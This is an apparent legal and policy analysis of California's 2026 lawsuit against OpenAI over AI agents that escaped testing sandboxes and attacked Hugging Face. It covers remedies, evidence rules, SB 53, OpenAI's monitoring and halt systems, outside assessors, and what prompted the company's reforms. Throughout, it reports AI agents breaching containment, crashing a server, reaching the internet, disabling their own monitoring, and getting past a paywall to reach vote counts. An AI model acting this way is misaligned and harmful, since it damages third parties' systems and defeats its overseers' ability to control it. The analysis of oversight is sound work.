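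| Misleading safety claims | Technical reports and an admission that sandboxes alone are not enough | Any remedy for people whom earlier assurances misled |
| Withheld information | Incident reports and a way for employees to propose disclosures | Details of every incident, which Bonta says his office still lacks |

OpenAI has done the most about safeguards. It has also conceded part of the allegation by describing the July models, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, as "operating with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". The reforms allow that practice to continue under stronger containment. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not claim the containment was impossible to breach. None of the four organisations inside the company is mainly testing it, so a judge would have to rely largely on OpenAI's word or appoint an expert.

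OpenAI's monitoring record before July is poor. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, collected the company's admissions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". On 27 June, 12 days before the attack began, staff traced suspicious agent activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

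In August OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

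If that rule covered the training run of 20 September, as it probably did, staff stopped the run about two hours late. The episode helps OpenAI because its monitors caught the agent without help from a victim, which they had not done in July. It also helps California, because OpenAI seems to have missed its own deadline within five weeks of announcing it, and Bonta alleges that the company doesn't follow its internal policies.

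Bonta's deception claim is harder to answer with reforms, because a candid statement in November does not make an assurance from last spring true. One of the older promises is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If a model under development reached a "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI would require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it planned to release the model. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework left the safeguards for a later update, and that OpenAI had classed its Astra model as Critical in hacking before writing them. OpenAI did announce new safeguards for Astra and slowed the model's training in the meantime. A court might therefore disagree with Bonta that OpenAI broke its promise, and find only that the framework was out of date. The example also concerns August, so it is weak evidence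 about the July tests.

Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* on 16 September that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. Under the November rules, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This could reveal incidents that managers would rather keep quiet. But OpenAI still chooses what to publish, and more blog posts cannot satisfy a subpoena, which obliges it to produce what the state is legally entitled to see.

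### Whether a judge would still need to order changes

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The wording covers past conduct, but California courts use injunctions to prevent future harm. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), the Court of Appeal explained that an injunction does not apply to completed wrongs unless they will probably recur. The legislature added the words "has engaged" in 1992, and in *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005) the same court held that an injunction still required a threat of repetition.

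In *California Service Station Association v. Union Oil* (1991), the Court of Appeal assessed the risk of repetition as it stood when the trial court made its order. Anything OpenAI fixes before a judgment could therefore count in its favour, even if it does so after the suit was filed.

However, the California Supreme Court held in *Marin County Board of Realtors v. Palsson* (1976) that a court can still rule on a practice the defendant has voluntarily ended if the defendant could resume it at will.

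Under these cases, the main issue for OpenAI is whether its reforms will work and last. It is easier to believe that a company has changed if it has given up something valuable, and OpenAI can show that it has. Besides paying for monitoring, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October.

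California can answer that an agent got onto the internet a month after the August measures, and that OpenAI later reported agents inside the company disabling their monitoring. OpenAI could also drop these rules at any time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine, but told Axios that whether it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. A judge would have to weigh the same two factors, though Freedman was not giving a legal opinion.

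The reforms are therefore more likely to shape an injunction than to prevent one. A judge who wanted precise terms could borrow OpenAI's own, for example by ordering it to keep training frontier models offline and to maintain a halt system that works within 35 seconds. OpenAI would find it awkward to call its own published rules impractical, but it could reasonably object that they will become outdated and that it would have to return to court whenever it wanted to replace them. An injunction under this law would also expose OpenAI to penalties of up to $6,000 per intentional violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

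The nuisance claim depends less on whether OpenAI has stopped the conduct at issue. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld much of an order requiring companies to pay to remove lead paint from homes. The companies had stopped promoting the paint decades earlier, but it was still on the walls. By analogy, Bonta would have to identify a danger that OpenAI created and that still exists. Insecure testing would qualify, but if OpenAI has secured it, much less remains to abate than in the paint case. Passwords that agents copied, or links and packages they left on other people's sites, could be a smaller continuing hazard.

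Reforms would not cancel the civil penalties, because those punish past violations. When a court sets the amount, it considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, how long it lasted and whether it was wilful. OpenAI could cite its quick response after July, while Bonta could point to the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

### Whether California can use the repairs as evidence

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of repairs and precautions that a party takes after an event to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" in connection with it, if taking them earlier would have made the event less likely. The usual reason for such rules is that people would hesitate to fix a danger if the repair could be used to prove they were at fault. For example, if a shop owner adds a handrail after a customer falls on the stairs, the customer cannot use the new handrail to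 prove that the owner was negligent.

So Bonta could not easily use the fact that OpenAI now trains its models offline to argue that it was careless not to do so in July. But section 1151 does not exclude such evidence in every case. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle accident wanted to show that the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox. The California Supreme Court allowed the evidence because he was suing under strict product liability, which does not require negligence or other culpable conduct.

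Bonta might try to extend the reasoning in *Ault*. A business can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intent or negligence, so he could say his claim isn't about culpable conduct either. OpenAI could reply that *Ault* was about defective products, and that a complaint accusing it of "knowingly" testing dangerous models is plainly about culpable conduct. OpenAI seems to have the better argument where Bonta relies on knowledge and recklessness, and a weaker one where he only needs to show that a statement was likely to mislead.

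Section 1151 also restricts only the use of this evidence to prove fault. If OpenAI claimed that nobody could have run the July tests offline, Bonta could use the later change to show that it was possible. OpenAI will probably want to present the reforms itself, to show that an injunction is unnecessary. It could then hardly keep the judge from hearing about them, though it could still ask the judge not to treat them as proof of fault.

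Section 1151 probably would not exclude OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not run, because the admission describes the failure itself rather than a repair. The hearsay rule generally bars using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, but it has an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. OpenAI's technical reports, which the company cites as evidence of openness, could therefore be some of California's most convenient evidence.

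### New promises and a new deception claim

A business practice is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove intent. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes this standard relevant to safety announcements. Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, and so be subject to consumer law, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled.

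Like Nike's statements, OpenAI's safety posts describe the company's own operations, and businesses that buy its models presumably read them. A statement such as "we monitor all internal uses involving tools" is specific enough to check. If OpenAI had left a group of agents unmonitored on the day it published that claim, California could call it false when made. Pachocki's vaguer promise in September to hold back "as needed" would be much harder for the state to use.

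Breaking a sincere promise is not necessarily deceptive. A missed 30-minute deadline could be a mistake, but repeated misses would be more damaging if OpenAI knew about them and kept advertising the rule. OpenAI reduces this risk when it admits uncertainty, as it did by not claiming that its sandboxes are unbreakable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". This wording makes the commitment less risky for OpenAI to publish but also harder to enforce.

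Bonta filed his complaint two days before OpenAI published the November rules, so he would have to amend or supplement it to add any claim about them.

### Whether the assessors' reports could reach the court

Parties to a California lawsuit can demand information that is relevant and not privileged, and they can subpoena people outside the case. A confidentiality agreement does not by itself make information privileged. A judge can still protect trade secrets, for example by letting only the lawyers and their experts read a document. OpenAI's redaction and attestation rules limit what the assessors may tell the public, but would not necessarily keep the same material from California.

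Bonta might not need to subpoena Transluce, because its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant. California could request the committee's copy, including the results about internal-only models that Transluce may not publish.

California can get an assessor's report more easily than it can use it at trial. The report is hearsay if the state offers it to prove that its contents are true, so the state would probably need the report's author to testify or an expert to examine the underlying records. The reports expected in 2027 will mostly concern models and safeguards from after July, so they would be better evidence of whether the danger continues than of who was at fault in the summer. OpenAI could also use the reports if Apollo or METR found that the company's monitoring now works well.

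The possibility of a subpoena could make the assessments worse. OpenAI has a reason to show assessors less while the case is pending, and employees may say less if a lawyer could later question them about what they said.

### What OpenAI agreed to in its 2025 restructuring

Bonta has another source of authority over OpenAI that does not depend on consumer or nuisance law. California's attorney general supervises charities, and OpenAI began as one. When it restructured in October 2025, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Together with a parallel statement by Delaware's attorney general, it contains 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The most relevant ones are:

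- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety and security of model development and deployment, and can require safeguards or stop a release.
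- The for-profit company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by September, and the deadline fell in late October.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that nobody had resisted.

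Power over releases would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's general oversight also covers development, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published the contract language defining "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had to approve such tests. They also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's members serve part-time, and the group found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

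The first page of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, so the memorandum appears to be a separate tool that he has not yet used in court. To show a breach of the memorandum, he would need evidence of how OpenAI's directors made a safety decision. His allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety comes close, but it concerns the company's general culture, not a board decision. The decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July could provide that evidence if it reached the directors. Staff may have made it without them, which would raise the separate question of whether the promised oversight existed in practice.

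Enforcing the memorandum could also embarrass Bonta, who negotiated it. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) shows that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations were already urging him to revisit the deal in May, before the attack. If he argued that the committee had failed, these organisations could reply that he had relied on it too heavily. The committee is in an uncomfortable position too. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but the committee is part of a defendant, and all its members except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board when OpenAI restructured.

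### What California's frontier AI law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The act protects whistleblowers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

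Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Hugging Face attack does not fit the categories that require death or injury. It might fit the category for a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. That category applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

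The agents escaped during a test of hacking, not of deception, so the first condition is probably met. The second is less certain. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could say that the July attack fell far short of that. California could reply that the company itself called the attack a "warning shot". The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

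OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company's practices meet SB 53 and European rules. It says the older Preparedness Framework still governs practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" that applies largely to models deployed externally. The new document also omits the older framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability. If the group has read it correctly, OpenAI would risk penalties for breaking the weaker framework but not directly for breaking the stronger one. That could help explain why Bonta chose broader laws for a case about internal tests.

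SB 53 does not require embedded assessors, offline training or a 35-second halt, so OpenAI's November rules go beyond it. If the company added these rules to its Frontier Governance Framework, the act would oblige it to follow them, which would make them enforceable without waiting for a court ruling. OpenAI could still weaken them later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

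## Whether the lawsuit prompted these moves

California's lawsuit almost certainly did not cause OpenAI to bring in outside assessors. It is also very unlikely to have led Pachocki to propose a common limit or Wang to publish his warning. Bonta's investigation, opened at least ten weeks before the suit, may have influenced when OpenAI announced the assessors and how much it was willing to show them. The summer's incidents explain more, because they led to both the suit and the promises OpenAI began to carry out in November.

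### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Governments, courts and campaigners | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records | Meta discloses that one of its models hacked another company |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | |
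| By 6 September | California opens a formal investigation | Pachocki calls for voluntary slowdowns |
| 12 September | | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman matches him |
| 22 September | | OpenAI publishes its terms for assessors |
| 28 September | Florida asks a judge to require outside oversight of OpenAI's new models | |
| 29 September | President Trump signs the White House Accord | Leaders of six companies sign it too |
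| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | OpenAI says it has notified 100 organisations of incidents |
| 14–15 October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Anthropic announces that METR's team has started work |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five AI companies | |
| 13 November | | Transluce dates its announcement of the OpenAI pilot |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI names its four assessors |
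| 18 November | | OpenAI publishes its rules for controlling frontier models |
| 20 November | | Alpöge announces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 22 November | Bonta describes the suit in his newsletter | Pachocki proposes a common limit, and Wang posts his warning |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans investigations | Kaplan replies to Pachocki |
| 5 December | | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a statement on cryptography |

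The dates can rule out a cause that came too late, but they can't show that an earlier event had any effect. Four explanations are worth testing against each move:

| Explanation | OpenAI's assessors | Pachocki's common limit | Wang's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suit caused it | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The suit or the investigation affected its timing | Possible, mainly through the investigation | Possible, but without evidence | Unlikely |
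| It came from the summer's incidents | Largely | Perhaps partly | Barely |
| It had another cause | Anthropic's pledge and the White House Accord | OpenAI's internal results | The Riemann proof |

### What OpenAI knew before the suit

From early August, OpenAI had reason to expect legal trouble. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told Altman to keep everything "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawyers usually send such letters when they think they may need the material for a case. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.

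Bonta's investigation was public by 6 September, the day Pachocki published his first essay. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". If so, OpenAI may have been dealing with his staff since July.

The subpoena came later, on 30 September 2026, 47 days before California Attorney General Bonta sued. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta said he had served it "yesterday", and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* confirms that he disclosed it on Thursday 1 October. Bonta's complaint refers to "subpoenas", but press coverage gives a date only for this one.

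No public evidence shows that OpenAI knew the suit would come on 16 November. It could have known, because attorneys general often warn a company before suing it, and OpenAI had recently told California Attorney General Bonta's office about its 80 losses of control. The web page with Bonta's press release has a creation time of 7:41 a.m. on Sunday 15 November, so the state was preparing by the day before he filed.

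### The assessors

Transluce had agreed the terms of its pilot before California sued on Monday 16 November, so the lawsuit did not prompt them. Its announcement is dated Friday 13 November and describes its access, its publication limits and a start in early December. Even if Transluce prepared the page for a joint release on Monday, the terms were set by Friday. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI signed its agreements with the assessors on 16 November, but that is probably just the day OpenAI announced them.

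Altman had made the promise behind the pilots nine weeks earlier, on the same day Amodei made his, and both Mowshowitz and NPR present it as following Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic, which California did not sue, let METR's team in a month before OpenAI named its assessors, and on broader terms. A laboratory could therefore take this step without being sued by California, although Anthropic faced other legal pressure.

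The Hugging Face attack is a better explanation for the pledges. Amodei gave it as one of his reasons, and Apollo Research used it to argue for working inside laboratories. Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had spent "the last couple of months" taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it began around the time OpenAI disclosed the attack. The idea was older. Apollo cited earlier critics of testing only finished models, including METR, which had made the case in January 2025. The attack probably made a chief executive willing to promise publicly what specialists had already been arguing for.

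The White House Accord then gave OpenAI a reason to follow through. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that the companies "are going to have to make (the commitments) more specific". Lehane also said it was in their own interest for people to feel that the companies were building AI safely. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

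None of this explains why OpenAI made the announcement on the day of the suit. Coincidence is more plausible than it first looks, because OpenAI published safety material on at least four of the ten weekdays from 9 to 20 November. A suit filed on a random weekday in that fortnight would have had at least a 40% chance of falling on the same day as some safety publication, and a 10% chance of falling on the same day as this one. Altman was also due to appear at a Semafor conference on 16 November, which Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) places in Menlo Park. According to NPR, he said there that outside opinions on safety would be "increasingly important and valuable". OpenAI may have wanted to release the news before he went on stage.

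OpenAI's reply to the suit also suggests that it did not time the announcement as a defence. The statement that Smalley reproduces lists five steps the company had taken since July but does not mention the four assessors it named that day. If OpenAI had rushed out the programme to counter the suit, it would probably have put the programme near the top of the list.

The investigation is harder to rule out as a cause than the suit. It was public before Altman made his pledge, and by November OpenAI was answering a subpoena and could see that a case might follow. A company in that position has an incentive to show that it welcomes scrutiny. However, OpenAI had published its terms for assessors eight days before Bonta served the subpoena, so the subpoena could at most have sped up an existing plan.

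The investigation may have influenced the terms more than the date. Lawyers defending a company tend to worry about new documents and employees speaking freely, and OpenAI limited the assessors' access to both documents and employees. That would help explain why Transluce got less than Altman had promised. But OpenAI could have set the same limits to protect trade secrets without any investigation, and it had recently dismissed three researchers over confidential information.

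If any lawsuit hurried the assessors, it was more likely Florida's than California's. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children who used ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported his argument that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. The motion was still pending in mid-November, and a working group of outside assessors would be an obvious response to it. By contrast, no published summary of Bonta's requests specifically mentions outside assessors.

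Even Florida's motion came 16 days after Altman's pledge. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI spokesperson Pusateri responded to the motion by saying that the company had stopped training its strongest models and would wait for further safeguards before starting again. But the pause had begun on 20 September, eight days before the motion, after an agent got onto the internet. Someone who saw only the motion and the statement could easily have concluded that Florida had forced OpenAI to stop.

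### OpenAI's control rules and the common limit

The rules that OpenAI published on 18 November look like stronger evidence that the suit affected timing. They came two days after the suit and deal with containment and monitoring, the subjects of Bonta's complaint. Several of the measures, including the central halt system, were older than the suit, though it might have led OpenAI to finish a document that staff had already drafted. But OpenAI had been publishing similar material since August, and it had its own reasons to explain the rules under which it had resumed training.

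Pachocki's proposal has less to do with the complaint. Ten weeks before the suit, he had already asked laboratories to slow down, and on 22 November he added a limit on log-perplexity as a way to measure when they should stop. If he had been answering California, he would more naturally have written about sandboxes, because such a limit does nothing to secure a test environment.

Pachocki's proposal is closer to what eight other states requested in October. According to Claims Journal, they want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Pachocki likewise wants companies to stop at a certain point until they can show better understanding and monitoring. The states sued after his September essay, however, so their lawsuit could have influenced the details of his proposal but not the basic idea.

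Fear of litigation would also have given Pachocki a reason to keep quiet. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports a suit in which the plaintiffs accuse leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. OpenAI was a defendant, and two months later Pachocki, its chief scientist, publicly invited competitors to agree on limits. A public invitation is not an agreement, and he may have had legal advice, but a company that mainly wanted to reduce its legal risk would probably have chosen another subject.

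The simplest explanation for the date is that OpenAI's figures run up to GPT-6.2, which it released in mid-November, so Pachocki could hardly have published the same chart much earlier. The fall in the number during 2026 also gave him a new reason for urgency. Altman linked the discussion to the White House Accord, not to any court case.

### Wang's post

Wang wrote two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and he based his argument on the proof. Meta is not a defendant in California's case, so the suit gave him no obvious reason to write. Meta had disclosed that one of its own models was behind a hack, one of the summer's incidents, but Wang's published argument is about mathematics and automated research.

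Meta is a defendant in the suit that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed on 12 November. That makes a legal motive less likely, because the plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' warnings about their own technology. They had already quoted Zuckerberg on the need to make sure "humanity maintains control over superintelligence", and ten days later Wang gave them a much stronger passage to quote. A defence lawyer is unlikely to have recommended this, and Meta had declined to comment when Reuters asked about the case.

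Meta had also been active in safety politics before the lawsuit. Duball cites Semafor's sources, who said that Zuckerberg had circulated a draft of the White House Accord before the executives met Trump. He had discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Wang's post might have reflected some of that earlier work, although he asked for more than the accord requires, without specifying what.

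Pachocki and Wang both published on Sunday, 22 November, and The News International reported that Bonta's newsletter about the suit came out the same day. The shared date is weak evidence that any of the three was responding to another, because Bonta sends a newsletter every week and the proof prompted Wang to write.

### What participants and commentators have said about a link

No participant quoted in press coverage up to early December says whether California's suit prompted any of these moves. Mowshowitz came closest to a denial when he wrote on 28 November that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything" when it brought in assessors. No court had ordered OpenAI to do so, but Florida was asking a judge for outside oversight at the time, so OpenAI was acting voluntarily under some pressure.

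Vinyas (2026) argues in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that if OpenAI really stonewalled Bonta's investigators, it is hard to believe that the company wrote its posts about transparency in good faith. This is a fair test of OpenAI's sincerity, but it is not evidence that the lawsuit prompted its safety moves. A company might admit assessors because it chose them and agreed to their limits, and still resist a subpoena whose scope it could not control.

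Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless California sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order issued before trial. If he was right, the suit gave OpenAI little reason to hurry in November. But the suit could still have hurt the company's reputation immediately, and reputation was the laboratories' main reason to keep their September promises.

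### Other pressure on the laboratories

The nonprofits' suit goes much further than California's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from further developing their most advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, represents them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

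Like Bonta, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law and start from the Hugging Face attack. They add incidents at other companies and elsewhere, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and they quote a statement Anthropic had just made to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

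The lawsuit came too late to have prompted the move on assessors, since the plaintiffs filed it only one day before the date on Transluce's announcement. Executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but weaker evidence that developing a model is an unfair business practice. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry under a consumer law. The suit could still influence the companies, because executives may avoid writing warnings like Wang's if plaintiffs use every warning as evidence.

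Other states had been suing OpenAI over different harms. Vinyas points out that most of them use the agents' escapes mainly to argue that OpenAI misled ChatGPT users, whereas Bonta treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. Some states ask for more precise remedies than he does, such as disclosing incidents or halting new models until third parties verify the safeguards. Duball also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, appeared to be stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at the end of September. OpenAI therefore had many reasons to look careful by November, and it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

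Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Duball cites an Axios report that a group of respected researchers was quietly guiding the companies' decisions and policy positions. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, which shows that the group's influence had limits. But the group could have pushed for outside assessors whether or not a state was investigating.

By mid-October, the European Commission had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. That plan became public too late to explain the November moves, but the October questions came early enough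 that they could have influenced them. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, that could be much more than California's penalties if a court counted only the 80 losses of control as violations. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing.

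US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress. Neither measure has become law.

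The threat of a ban gives companies a reason to propose milder limits, and Pachocki's plan would let development continue after each milestone. He has not said that the bill influenced him. Wang's effect on the political campaign is easier to see than its effect on him, because politicians who already wanted a ban or tighter limits used his post to argue for them. Sanders continued the campaign in early December with a Senate speech calling AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

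### The request about cryptography research

The evidence of official influence is better in a dispute from early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secure, and had told the US government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

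The companies responded publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A named agency reportedly made a request to the companies on a specific subject, and they made a public statement on the same subject within days, so it is reasonable to think the agency influenced at least the statement. But the companies did not announce the main thing it had asked for, and they may have restricted access to the findings before it asked. They were evidently worried about the problem already, since they had raised it with the government themselves.

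Nobody has reported that Bonta requested any of the November moves, such as admitting assessors, publishing OpenAI's log-perplexity or proposing a limit to its competitors. His lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence, because California can ask for drafts of the assessors' agreements and for internal messages about when to announce them. If those messages mention the investigation, the case that it affected the timing will be much stronger.
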